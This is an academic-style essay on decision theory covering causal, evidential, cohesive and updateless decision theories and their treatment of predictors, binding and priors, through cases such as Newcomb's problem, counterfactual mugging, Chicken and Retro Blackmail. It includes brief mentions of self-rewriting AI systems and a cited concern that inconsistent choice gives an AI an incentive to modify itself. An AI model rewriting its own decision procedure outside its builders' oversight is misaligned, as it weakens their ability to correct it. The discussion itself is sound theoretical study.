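# Choosing as if from an earlier vantage point: retroactive and open-minded updatelessness in agents that rewrite themselves

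## Why a causal agent that rewrites itself stays exposed to earlier commitments

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. The most widely accepted version, causal decision theory (CDT), says that an agent should pick the act with the best causal consequences, treating what is already settled as fixed. This rule runs into trouble when the agent meets a predictor, another agent that forecasts its policy (its full plan for what to do after each possible observation) and acts on the forecast. An agent that always makes the best of its present situation is easy to forecast and therefore easy to threaten, because whoever moves first can make giving in its best remaining option.

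A causal agent can foresee this. If it can rewrite itself, as a computer program might, it has good causal reasons to become an agent that does not give in, since people who learn of the change will stop threatening it. But rewriting itself does not protect it from a predictor whose forecast, or whose commitment to a course of action, rests on facts that the rewriting does not affect. Two proposals for solving this problem have come out of work on updateless choice, in which an agent judges its plans from an earlier state of knowledge than its current one.

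### Newcomb's problem and the reason to rewrite oneself

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if he expected the agent to take that box alone.

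A causal agent takes both boxes. The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice cannot change its probability q that the million is there. One box is worth q × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. But agents who reason this way mostly find the opaque box empty. Judged before the prediction, the policy of taking one box has the higher expected payoff, and this can hold even if the predictor is fallible. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time, in which case one-boxers expect $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000.

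Some philosophers see no flaw in taking both boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the choice and argues that Newcomb's problem could quite plausibly arise in the real world. In a passage reproduced in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, the philosopher James Joyce imagines a two-boxer, Rachel, who admits she wishes she were the type who takes only one box. She still denies that she should take only one, because she cannot now change her type. But if she could have changed it before the forecast, by her own rule she should have done so. The case for rewriting oneself therefore does not depend on thinking that two-boxing is a mistake.

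*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) includes a diagram with an arrow to the prediction from the agent's decision theory, but not from its act. The theory can affect the prediction because a predictor may pick up signs of it in the agent's eye movements, body language or neural activity. An agent that changes its theory early enough therefore changes the prediction through ordinary physical causes.

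### Counterfactual mugging and updateless choice

In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent gets bad news before it chooses, unlike in Newcomb's problem. A perfectly honest and accurate predictor tells the agent that he has just tossed a fair coin and that it came up tails, so he asks for $100. Had it come up heads, he would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent was one that would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent had never heard of the arrangement before the toss, and the two will not meet again.

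Paying now gains the agent nothing, because the coin landed tails and the $10,000 would have been paid only on heads. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying on tails had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

An updateless agent pays because it chooses the policy that is best by a fixed prior and follows that policy whatever it later observes. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes a given body of evidence into account, and here it is a half each for heads and tails. When the agent sees tails, it does what its policy prescribes for tails, but it does not update the probabilities it uses to rank policies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates this into two departures from ordinary choice. The agent selects its decision rule instead of a single decision, and it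 does not condition on its observations while selecting. An agent needs both to act as it would ideally have bound itself to act.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a general argument for choosing whole policies. An agent that does so can always pick the policy that mimics an agent responding to its evidence step by step, whereas the step-by-step agent cannot always mimic the best policy. This holds as long as everyone scores policies by the same prior. Someone who has seen tails and scores by what she now knows will find the paying policy $100 worse than refusing. Which policy is best therefore depends on the vantage point, also called time 0, which is the state of knowledge from which one judges it.

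### Alice, the predictor and the rewriting at 7 pm

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin give one driver, Alice, an opponent who can predict her and who moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. The case where both swerve can be ignored, because she always prefers to dare if he swerves. Alice can either yield, which means swerving only if he dares, or dare whatever he does. The predictor dares if her policy is to yield, so she gets −1, and swerves if her policy is always to dare, so she gets 0.

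Suppose the predictor forecasts Alice's policy and makes his move at 6 pm. At 7 pm Alice gets the power to rewrite herself. At 8 pm she sees his move and responds.

If the power had come at 5 pm, Alice, who follows CDT, would have seen that her choice between the two policies would affect what the predictor found when he examined her at 6 pm, and therefore his move. CDT alone would have led her to make herself unyielding. He would have swerved, and she would have scored 0.

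At 7 pm the same calculation favors keeping the yielding policy, because he has already moved. Let q be her probability that he dared. If she keeps the yielding policy, she expects −1 × q, because she loses 1 if he dared and nothing if he swerved. If she makes herself unyielding, she expects −10 × q. Rewriting herself therefore lowers her expected payoff by 9q, with no gain that she, as a causal agent, counts as an effect of the rewrite. Unless she is certain that he swerved, she leaves herself able to yield. At 8 pm she finds that he dared, and she swerves.

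However, the predictor was forecasting what Alice would do at 8 pm, and a good forecast made at 6 pm accounts for any change she would make to herself at 7. If she had been an agent that makes itself unyielding even that late, he would have foreseen it and swerved. He dared because he expected her to reason as she did. Earlier movers keep this advantage over a causal agent even when it can modify itself.

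How much she loses this way depends on how accurate the predictor is. Suppose it identifies her policy correctly with probability r and otherwise mistakes it for the opposite one. An unyielding Alice then expects −10(1 − r) and a yielding one expects −r, so being unyielding does better only if r is above 10/11, or about 91%. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing does better whenever r is above 50.05%.

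### Son of CDT

"Son of CDT" is a name for the agent that a causal agent would build or become. It is updateless about what depends causally on the rewriting, and causal about everything else. The online reference work Arbital uses the name and gives the example of an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 in the morning and faces Newcomb's problem at 9. The rewritten agent takes one box if the predictor scanned its brain at 8, and both if he scanned it at 6. Arbital adds that the predictor is equally well informed either way, since he foresees the rewriting, and that the agent runs the same program at 9 in both cases. The cases differ only in whether the agent at 7 could regard the prediction as an effect of its rewriting.

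Soares and Fallenstein describe the same successor without using the name. A causal agent at time t would rewrite itself to act, from then on, in whatever way was best according to its causal reasoning at time t. They show that the result can look arbitrary, using an agent that someone is about to copy and set against its copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. Immediately after the copying, it would not do so, even though its preferences and the game ahead are the same.

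The rewriting protects Alice when it causally affects the predictor's move. The 7 pm cutoff in these examples is only a proxy for that, because a move can come after the rewriting without depending on it. The table gives some cases for an Alice who became Son of CDT at 7 pm and meets each predictor afterwards.

| What the predictor's dare rests on | Does it depend causally on the 7 pm rewriting? | Alice's answer |
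|---|---|---|
| A scan at 6 pm; he commits himself at 6 pm | No | Swerves |
| A scan at 6 pm; he commits himself at 9 pm | No | Swerves |
| A scan at 8 pm; he commits himself at 9 pm | Yes | Dares |
| A model of her built far away, which no signal from the rewriting has reached by 9 pm | No | Swerves |

A rational predictor will not dare after the 8 pm scan, because he can see what would happen if he did. After each of the other three scans, he dares and gets his way.

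Soares and Fallenstein built a scenario of the second kind, which they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. The system can rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides. A causal system will not use this chance to make itself incapable of paying, because the researcher will base his decision on the old code, which the system can no longer change. If the old code convinces him that the system will pay, he will release the virus whether or not the system has rewritten itself. The system would then lose $100 million if it can pay and $150 million if it can't. Soares and Fallenstein reckon that such a system might spend up to $49 million to keep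 the ability to pay.

Rewriting itself at the first moment of its life would not help the system either, since the researcher works from the code it started with. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues point out that if the prediction in Newcomb's problem is based on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT favours taking both boxes from every standpoint after birth. Later generations remain exposed too, because, according to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agent that the successor creates will still treat the moment when the original causal agent first wrote code as special, and will care whether a predictor's knowledge comes causally after that moment.

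How serious the exposure is in practice depends on who holds an early and accurate model of the agent. Probably nobody holds such a model of a human being, but for software it could be anyone who kept a copy, beginning with the programmers. This reasoning is about idealised agents, and some writers dispute whether a real causal agent would write the exception for old forecasts into its successor.

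### Two ways past the cutoff

One proposal is that when Alice rewrites herself at 7 pm, she adopts the policy that would have been best given some earlier state of knowledge, such as the one she had at 5 pm, before the forecast. Given what she knew then, the unyielding policy is best, so she becomes unyielding, and a predictor who foresaw this at 6 pm will have swerved. If the predictor relies on her original code or her DNA, no moment in her life is early enough, and she has to judge from a state of knowledge that precedes her existence. "Retroactive updatelessness" is a descriptive label for this idea, not an established name, and the people who have discussed it mostly describe it case by case. The drawback is that if the predictor dared anyway, Alice drives into him and gets −10 by following a policy that would have helped her only if events had gone differently.

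The other proposal, open-minded updatelessness, addresses the fact that an agent that fixes its policy early, perhaps to commit before its rivals do, can only consider the possibilities it has thought of by then. Alice, for example, may never have conceived of a driver who dares no matter what she does. Coming to conceive of such a possibility is called awareness growth, which differs from learning whether the possibility is true. Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it keeps its original plan regardless. An open-minded agent works out the prior it should have had at time 0, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior. This also applies to forecasts made before the agent thought of them. If Alice first thinks of a predictor who forecast her behavior at 6 pm late in the evening, she can ask which policy she should have followed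 from the outset with such predictors in mind.

Both proposals ask an agent to act on probabilities that it does not now hold, and in some versions never held, so the instruction may be incoherent or may fail to single out one policy. The choice of prior also matters, because a prior from 5 pm, one from before Alice existed, and one that reflects no evidence at all could each favour a different answer to the same dare. In the 7 pm calculation, reaching back lost Alice 9q and gained her nothing she could count, and a proposal that would serve her well is of little use if, as a causal agent, she would never adopt it.

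## Acting on the plan one would have bound oneself to: the philosophers' debate, 2004 to 2010

An agent that rewrites itself commits itself irrevocably to a future course of action, which philosophers call binding. Alice got that power an hour too late, and many agents never have it. When such an agent does badly by following a standard decision rule, one can blame the rule or the agent's circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, blamed the circumstances. Christopher Meacham disagreed, and to make his case he proposed a rule by which an agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do, even if it never had the chance.

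### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first being half the apple, the next a quarter, then an eighth and so on. He offers them to Eve one by one at ever shorter intervals and finishes in two minutes. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) gives each piece a value to Eve equal to its fraction of the apple, and gives losing Eden a value of −10.

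Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others. Taking the first piece then gains her 1/2 whatever else she does. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she loses Eden anyway, and if she is going to take only finitely many, taking one more will not make her lose it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have ended with 0 by refusing every piece and about 0.999 by stopping after ten. She can foresee this before the first offer, but she will still take every piece.

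Arntzenius and colleagues accept that reason requires Eve to take every piece. They reject a further norm that would condemn the whole sequence, because people face one decision at a time and such a norm would not motivate anyone. They think agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". If she could bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more, causal decision theory would let her. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) gives a reason for unease about this verdict by comparing Eve's position to having circular preferences, a paradigm of irrationality.

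Two choices are enough to produce the same problem if the agent's beliefs are unusual enough. Gretel assigns a probability of 1/3 to a dart having landed in a certain region of a board, but whichever clue about its position she hears next will raise that probability to 2/3. (This can happen only if there are infinitely many clues she might hear.) Before the clue, she accepts a bet that pays her $2 if the dart is outside the region and costs her $3 if it is inside. After the clue, she accepts a bet that pays her $2 if the dart is inside and costs her $3 if it is outside. Each bet is worth about 33 cents to her when she accepts it, but together they lose her $1 wherever the dart landed. If she could bind herself, she would commit at the start to declining the second bet.

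### What else changes if binding excuses a rule

Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle. It holds that if a decision theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Arntzenius and his co-authors confirmed to him that this was their view. He then shows that the principle favors one side in several other disputes.

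Evidential decision theory, the main rival of causal decision theory (CDT), ranks an act by how well the agent can expect to do given that she performs it. Its followers take one box in Newcomb's problem and usually get the million, so they ask causal agents, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Causal theorists answer with cases in which evidential agents end up poorer. In a case by Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she is going to win, $2 is better than $1, and if she is going to lose, losing $1 is better than losing $2. An evidential agent therefore always backs the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the predictor,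 backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

An evidential agent who can bind herself will commit to the Yankees before the predictor speaks, so by the Binding Principle the baseball case no longer counts against her theory. The principle does not help causal theory in Newcomb's problem, because no binding can influence a forecast made before the agent was born. Arntzenius and his co-authors are causal decision theorists, yet their principle leaves their theory in a weaker position than its rival in this dispute, because of the same gap that left Alice exposed at 7 pm.

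In other cases the principle helps causal theory. In Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has used an excellent prediction to decide whether to wait for him in Damascus or Aleppo. As soon as he settles on one city, he has reason to think the other is safer. If he has to walk there step by step, he may spend four hours turning back and forth in the desert. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go. The principle also answers the complaint that an agent who judges by causal theory will sometimes judge another rule better to live by, since in cases like Eve's she can bind herself to do what that rule recommends.

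Meacham nevertheless rejects the principle, comparing it to an older defense of causal theory. Some philosophers had pointed out that the man in Death in Damascus would have no problem if he could choose his city by tossing a coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee, since he would then have an even chance of living. Meacham argues that a man with such a coin is in a different and better situation, and that what he should do is irrelevant when we judge advice to a man without one. Likewise, Eve with the power to bind herself is in a different situation from Eve without it.

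Meacham grants a weaker claim, that a result doesn't count against a particular decision rule if every rule would lead an unbound agent to it. This would defend causal decision theory only if no rule could keep an unbound Eve in Eden, and he constructs one that can.

### Cohesive decision theory

The rule uses credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. It also uses comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of her current credences, her current utilities (how much she values each outcome) and the acts open to her. An agent who follows the rule does three things:

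1. She recovers her initial credences, ic, and her initial utilities, iu.
2. She scores each comprehensive strategy S by its cohesive expected utility, CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w), which adds up the value of every possible world w, weighted by how likely w is on the supposition that she follows S.
3. She finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act it assigns to the problem in front of her.

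In the evidential version, ic(w : S) is the ordinary conditional probability of w given S. In the causal version, it is the probability w would have if S were made true and everything S does not influence stayed the same.

As with any updateless agent, new evidence does not change the scores. After hearing her clue, Gretel thinks it 2/3 likely that the dart is in the region. But she declines the second bet, because by her initial credences the plan of accepting it was worth (1/3 × $2) − (2/3 × $3), a loss of about $1.33.

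Meacham gives a second version in the main text, which he calls cohesive decision theory₂. It scores a plan S as CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σ icᵢ(w : S) × u(w), where cr is the agent's present credence function, the icᵢ are the initial credences she thinks she may have had, and u is her present utility function. She need not know what she first believed, because she can average over the possibilities. Someone who once cared only about happiness and now cares only about money would rank plans by happiness in the original version and by money in this one.

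The remaining version, in the paper's footnote 34, covers many agents at once. A global strategy gives every possible agent a comprehensive strategy, and its score is GCoEU(G) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σ oupᵢ(w : G) × u(w). The oupᵢ are candidates for the objective ur-prior, the credences that any rational agent would hold with no evidence. Each agent does her part in the best global strategy. Arntzenius and his co-authors imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding for Eve about a single piece of apple, and conclude that each should recommend taking his piece. Under the causal form of the first two versions, each adviser would still recommend taking his piece, because his strategy doesn't influence the others. The global version ranks any arrangement in which only finitely many advisers say "take" above the one in which they all do.

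### Which credences count as initial?

These formulas all depend on ic, and Meacham gives three ways to read it in the same footnote. It could be the credence function the agent actually had first, but he finds this arbitrary, since nothing obvious favors her first credences over her last. He prefers to read it as her ur-prior, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. He calls Bayesians objective if they hold that all agents share one ur-prior, and subjective if they let it vary from agent to agent. The third reading, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, takes ic to be the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

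Meacham's later paper on how beliefs should respond to evidence, *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, draws finer distinctions. An agent's ur-prior might be her evidential standards, roughly what she now finds plausible apart from any evidence. Or it might be any function that, combined with her evidence at each time, yields her credences at that time.

Two kinds of agent show the differences. The first, Meacham's example, is a robot whose makers switch it on with evidence already in its memory. Suppose the evidence is that the coin in counterfactual mugging landed tails, and the predictor now asks the robot for $100. Paying is the better plan only if the prior probability of heads is above 1/101. The second kind has no first moment, because it has always existed, its life runs in a loop through time, or it exists at every instant after noon but not at noon itself.

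| Reading of the initial credences | Robot that wakes up knowing "tails" | Agent with no first moment |
|---|---|---|
| Actual first credences | Heads has probability 0, so it refuses | It has none, so there is nothing to rank plans by |
| Credences it ought to have with no evidence | Heads has probability 1/2, so it pays | Makes no difference |
| Present evidential standards | It pays if it now finds a fair coin plausible | Makes no difference, but its best plan may change when its standards do |
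| Any function that fits its credences at every time | Functions with heads at 1/2 and at 1/1000 fit equally well, so the answer is open | Such a function can exist, but there may be several |

Using the rational credences closest to the agent's first ones could repair the first reading, but only for agents that had first credences. For an agent that had none, every rational credence function is equally close, so the rule permits almost anything. Humans face this problem too, since nobody could name the moment when an infant acquired its first credences. The no-evidence reading avoids the problem because it does not refer to a particular time. But it requires the agent to know what it would be rational to believe on no evidence, which is harder to find out than what it once believed.

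### Alice at 8 pm

Suppose that Alice follows cohesive decision theory and that her initial credences give some probability s to one day playing Chicken against a driver who has predicted her policy, with 99% accuracy. With the payoffs from before (−1 if she swerves from a dare, −10 if both dare), never yielding to such drivers has an expected payoff of −0.10 × s, and yielding has one of −0.99 × s. Never yielding is therefore the better plan for any s above zero, so when Alice sees at 8 pm that the driver has dared, she still dares.

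Alice can do this without being rewritten at 7 pm. Meacham stresses that his rule does not require an agent to have made plans or commitments, or to have had foresight or special willpower. She does badly if she faces a dare, but a predictor who is right 99% of the time dares against an agent like her in only one game in a hundred.

The calculation assumes that the predictor's move depends on her strategy, and the two versions interpret this dependence differently. The evidential version requires only that his forecast be good evidence of her strategy, while the causal version requires her strategy to influence the forecast. A scan at 6 pm meets the causal requirement, because relative to her initial credences the scan lies in the future and her strategy will help to cause its result. Her strategy cannot influence a forecast made from her parents' DNA before she existed, so in that case the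 causal version treats the chance p that he dares as fixed, compares −p for yielding with −10p for never yielding, and has her swerve.

Replacing her first credences with an ur-prior does not help, because it may change p but cannot change what her strategy causes. Judging plans from an earlier state of knowledge therefore closes the gap completely only if the agent also stops ranking them by their causal effects. Meacham concludes that his rules escape the "why ain'cha rich" argument, but given his own example of a predictor who acts before the agent is born, only the evidential rules seem to.

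### Does a binding one never made give a reason?

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss an agent who makes a plan without binding herself to it, then finds when the time comes that she can expect to gain by departing from it. They ask, "But why stick to it?" If a plan she actually made gives her no reason to follow it, a plan she only would have made seems even less likely to give her one. Meacham reports a similar complaint from several people, who told him that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones.

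He replies that the complaint can mean two things. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current credences, the complaint assumes the rule in dispute. If the complaint is a request for grounds to believe cohesive decision theory, the grounds are the same kind as for any decision rule, namely that it gives the intuitively right answers.

I think the best reply on his behalf goes a little further.

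Talk of what Alice would have bound herself to only describes which act the rule selects. The hypothetical binding is not supposed to be the source of her reason, and she is not keeping a promise. In the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, by contrast, a plan the agent really made carries weight, so it would matter that Alice had made none.

This answers the charge that the rule rests on a fictitious commitment, but the rule must then be justified by its answers in particular cases, and those are mixed. Eve's case is supposed to show the rule at its best. No finite plan is best for her, since taking one more piece always improves it, so Meacham counts any plan close enough to the upper limit as permissible. If she had really committed herself to stopping at the millionth piece, she would stop there. Without that commitment, some acceptable plan includes whichever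 piece Satan is offering, so the rule never forbids her to continue, even until she has taken them all. Meacham acknowledges that his rule only permits her to stop, whereas the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen can require her to stop if she has planned to.

He also concedes that an alcoholic who follows his rule will go to a bar she enjoys even if she believes she will probably start drinking there, because the rule has her evaluate the plan of going and staying sober as though she were sure to carry it out.

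*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes up a harsher test, Bomb, devised by the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must choose between two transparent boxes, Left, which is free, and Right, which costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in Left if he predicted that she would take Right, and has left it empty otherwise. She sees the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict her again. By her credences from before the prediction, always taking Left is the better plan unless she values her life at more than about $10²⁶, because it saves $100 almost every time. A cohesive agent with such credences therefore takes Left and dies, acting on a commitment she never made. By Meacham's own test, anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the rule.

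## Updateless decision theory and vantage points before the agent existed, from 2009

Meacham's causal agent swerves when the other driver has forecast her policy from her parents' DNA, because nothing she does can influence that forecast. A theory published the year before Meacham's paper does not require such influence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, posted it on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's counterfactual mugging, and notes that the name "updateless decision theory" came later.

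### The rule

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives an input X, containing all the AI's memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. It chooses by working out what would follow if it returned Y on X instead of something else. Some of the consequences are purely logical. Any program that calls S on X receives Y, and so does any program that calls a different algorithm with the same outputs as S. Similarly, two pocket calculators show the same answer to the same sum, although neither causes the other's answer. An accurate predictor is like the second calculator, even if it made its prediction before the agent was switched on.

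Dai treats the physical universe as one of these programs, with S running somewhere inside it. The AI doesn't know which program its universe is, so it has a list of candidates, a probability for each and a utility function over the ways they might run. It returns the output with the highest expected utility. After seeing X, the AI still considers the universes in which S never receives X. It can ignore such a universe if its choice makes no difference there, because that universe adds the same amount to every option's expected utility, but the universe matters if a predictor there has forecast the choice.

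Dai writes out counterfactual mugging as a short program, and an AI that follows this rule therefore pays. It should pay even if the predictor is fallible, as long as choosing to pay raises the chance of the predictor predicting that it will pay by more than one percentage point.

Another of Dai's examples shows that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states the probability of red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the color that comes up. Judged before the first draw, the best policy is always to state the share of red among the remaining balls. An AI with this policy says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball, as an updating agent would. It can do this without updating because its policy specifies an answer for every possible sequence of earlier draws.

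Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time. In 2010 he corrected it because of cases like the following. Two copies of an agent see the numbers 1 and 2 respectively, and they win only if they press different buttons. A copy that asks only what to do on seeing 1 cannot settle what the other will do on seeing 2. The corrected version chooses a whole plan, such as "left on 1, right on 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it formally. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

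EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible history of all the candidate universes, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the mapping with the highest score and only then applies it to its actual input.

### The builders' prior

In Dai's design, programmers write the candidate universes and the utility function into the code. On an early reading of the theory, the agent therefore always weighs possible worlds by how probable the programmers thought them when writing the code.

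This makes sense from the builders' side. Suppose they will receive whatever the agent earns, and they know that a predictor might one day toss a coin and ask it for $100. However unlikely that is, an agent that pays has a higher expected value to them than one that refuses. A LessWrong wiki article, *Updateless Decision Theory*, adds a safety concern. Causal and evidential agents refuse when the predictor asks, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. This inconsistency gives an AI an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

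In the discussion under his post, Dai suggested a one-line version of the idea: "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI imagines that its creator had unlimited time to fill in a table with the best output for every possible input, and it returns the entry for the input it has received. One commenter asked what happens if the predictor made his forecast before the creator started writing code. A creator who follows CDT will reason that the code cannot change the forecast, so an AI that pays can only lose him $100. Dai agreed that this AI would not pay. This is the same problem as Alice's at 7 pm, except that the cutoff is now the moment the creator starts writing code.

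The commenter suspected that a consistent design would go further back. If an earlier agent had created the creator, the AI ought to decide by that agent's beliefs, since it should not matter which predecessor is called the "creator". But the commenter couldn't state this intuition precisely enough to prove or refute it.

### Why the vantage point has to precede the agent

In Dai's theory, a forecast can depend on the agent's policy no matter how early the predictor made it. The agent must also judge from an early enough vantage point, because a state of knowledge that already includes another person's choice treats that choice as settled. Suppose Alice is a program, and before her builders write her, they learn that a driver has studied their plans and decided to dare. If she judges by what they knew then, she takes his dare as given and swerves. To treat it as a response to her policy,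 she must judge from a state of knowledge that leaves his choice open. When people reason about an agent's code before running it, that state of knowledge has to predate the agent.

Others may even reason about the code when deciding whether to create the agent. Suppose a program aims to get as many trees planted as possible and can raise enough money for 1,000. A foundation will run the program only if it predicts that the program will hand over a tenth of the money to cover costs. Once the program is running, handing over the money means 100 fewer trees, so a program whose prior takes its own existence for granted will keep it. If the prior leaves its existence open, handing over the money leads to 900 trees and keeping it leads to none, because the foundation would never have run a program that kept it. Under retroactive updatelessness, the program pays even though it is already running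 and nobody can undo that.

### Alice judges from 5 pm

Alice can apply the same method without going back to before she existed, by adopting at 7 pm the policy that was best given what she knew at 5 pm. Suppose she thought then that the other driver was probably a perfect predictor, but that there was some chance, p(C), that he was "crazy" and would dare no matter what she did. She can't tell the two kinds of driver apart by looking.

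If Alice always dares, she gets 0 against the predictor and −10 against the crazy driver, so her expected payoff is −10p(C). If she swerves when the other driver dares, both kinds of driver will dare, and she gets −1. Always daring is therefore better when p(C) is below 1/10. It gives her an expected payoff of −0.5 when p(C) is 5% and −2 when p(C) is 20%. If the predictor errs once in a hundred games, the threshold falls to about 9%.

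The difficult case is when Alice sees the other driver dare at 8 pm. A perfect predictor never dares against an Alice who always dares, so this driver must be crazy. She knows that her policy could not have deterred him, and that she will get −10 by daring and −1 by swerving. She dares anyway and crashes. If p(C) is 5%, she can expect five crashes over 100 evenings and a total of −50, while an Alice who yields loses 1 every evening and ends with −100. Her policy does better only because the other driver swerves on the remaining evenings.

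She would do better still if she could make an exception for crazy drivers, but a dare is the only sign of craziness she has, and an exception for everyone who dares would mean yielding to every dare. She can make exceptions for other kinds of evidence, though. Suppose a radio station sometimes reports at 5:30 that 30% of that evening's drivers are crazy, and no driver can influence the report. Her 5 pm plan can include yielding on those evenings, because −1 is better than −3. Yielding after the report doesn't make such reports more common, the way yielding to dares encourages more of them.

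### How far back?

The 5 pm vantage point works for a predictor who examines Alice at 6, but not for one who studied her before she existed. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth (2025) asked how far back an updateless agent should go. He had spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and found that they disagreed. He describes a strong view, perhaps the original one, that the agent should go back as early as possible, even to before its creation, in case others reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it.

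At that point, Wyeth observes, the agent knows nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish. Unless a prior captures something about reality, it is just a set of mistaken beliefs, and an agent that acts on sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never discover its error. He thinks that reasonable priors usually converge as evidence accumulates, but that updatelessness removes this reassurance. Going back before the agent's creation would massively amplify any fault in the prior, and he doubts that any prior is safe for this purpose unless it contains near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

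A variation on counterfactual mugging shows how the amplification works. Every morning a predictor tosses a coin and makes Nesov's offer, but the coin has two tails. An updating agent that is wrongly certain the coin is fair loses nothing, because it sees tails and refuses to pay. An updateless agent with the same certainty pays $100 every morning indefinitely. If its prior had given a 1% chance to a two-tailed coin, it would have stopped after thirteen payments, because by that prior a longer run of tails from a fair coin is too rare to justify paying again. A prior built from pure reason would have to give some weight to every such possibility in advance, and it would also have to include a value for Alice's p(C).

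One defense of starting from ignorance appeals to the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, the hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists. If so, choosing a policy that does well on average across all structures doesn't reflect ignorance about which world is real, because they all are. Dai suggested making this multiverse the default setting for a general decision theory, arguing that nobody can rule it out. Wyeth replies that he sees no direct reason to believe in it, and that agents reason about many possible worlds in order to succeed in the real one. Even if the multiverse exists, he doubts that an agent with realistic computing power could reason about it or form preferences over it. He expects any agent that did so to lose out locally to agents that care only about our universe. He adds that people arrived at theories of agency by observing the agents around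 them, so it is odd to give those observations a lower status than a theory meant for all possible worlds.

Wyeth considers a more moderate vantage point, at or shortly after the agent's creation, when it knows at least the basic facts about the universe. He argues that an agent with limited computing power can't think through every useful commitment at the start, so it has to make them retroactively as it comes to see their value. This gives a reason for acting on commitments one never made, but it does not extend to a time before the agent existed. He objects even more strongly to also going back to an earlier state of mathematical belief, since an agent could then follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

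Wyeth says he would not build a robot this way. He allows that someone might construct a prior under which almost every commitment looks bad until the agent has become intelligent, but he knows of none. He favors what LessWrong writers call Son of EDT, an agent that uses evidential decision theory to choose its policy given everything it currently knows. At 7 pm, before she has seen the other driver's move, an evidential Alice treats making herself unyielding as evidence that he foresaw it and swerved. She therefore makes herself unyielding whenever p(C) is below 1/10, without going back to any earlier vantage point. But if she has already seen him dare, she yields, and an evidential tree-planting program that knows it is running keeps the money. Wyeth expects differences from updateless theory only around the agent's creation, and he doesn't think they are important. If others hold copies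 of the agent's code, however, these differences may arise with many of its predictors. He admits that his alternative has the same problem with priors if the agent can rewrite itself from its first moment, when it still knows almost nothing, which he compares to handing a newborn a screwdriver.

### Whose preferences?

Ranking policies from a vantage point requires utilities as well as probabilities. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned the usual assumption that the agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge but keeps its present utility function. He asks how the agent could know what it cares about if it has gone back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is.

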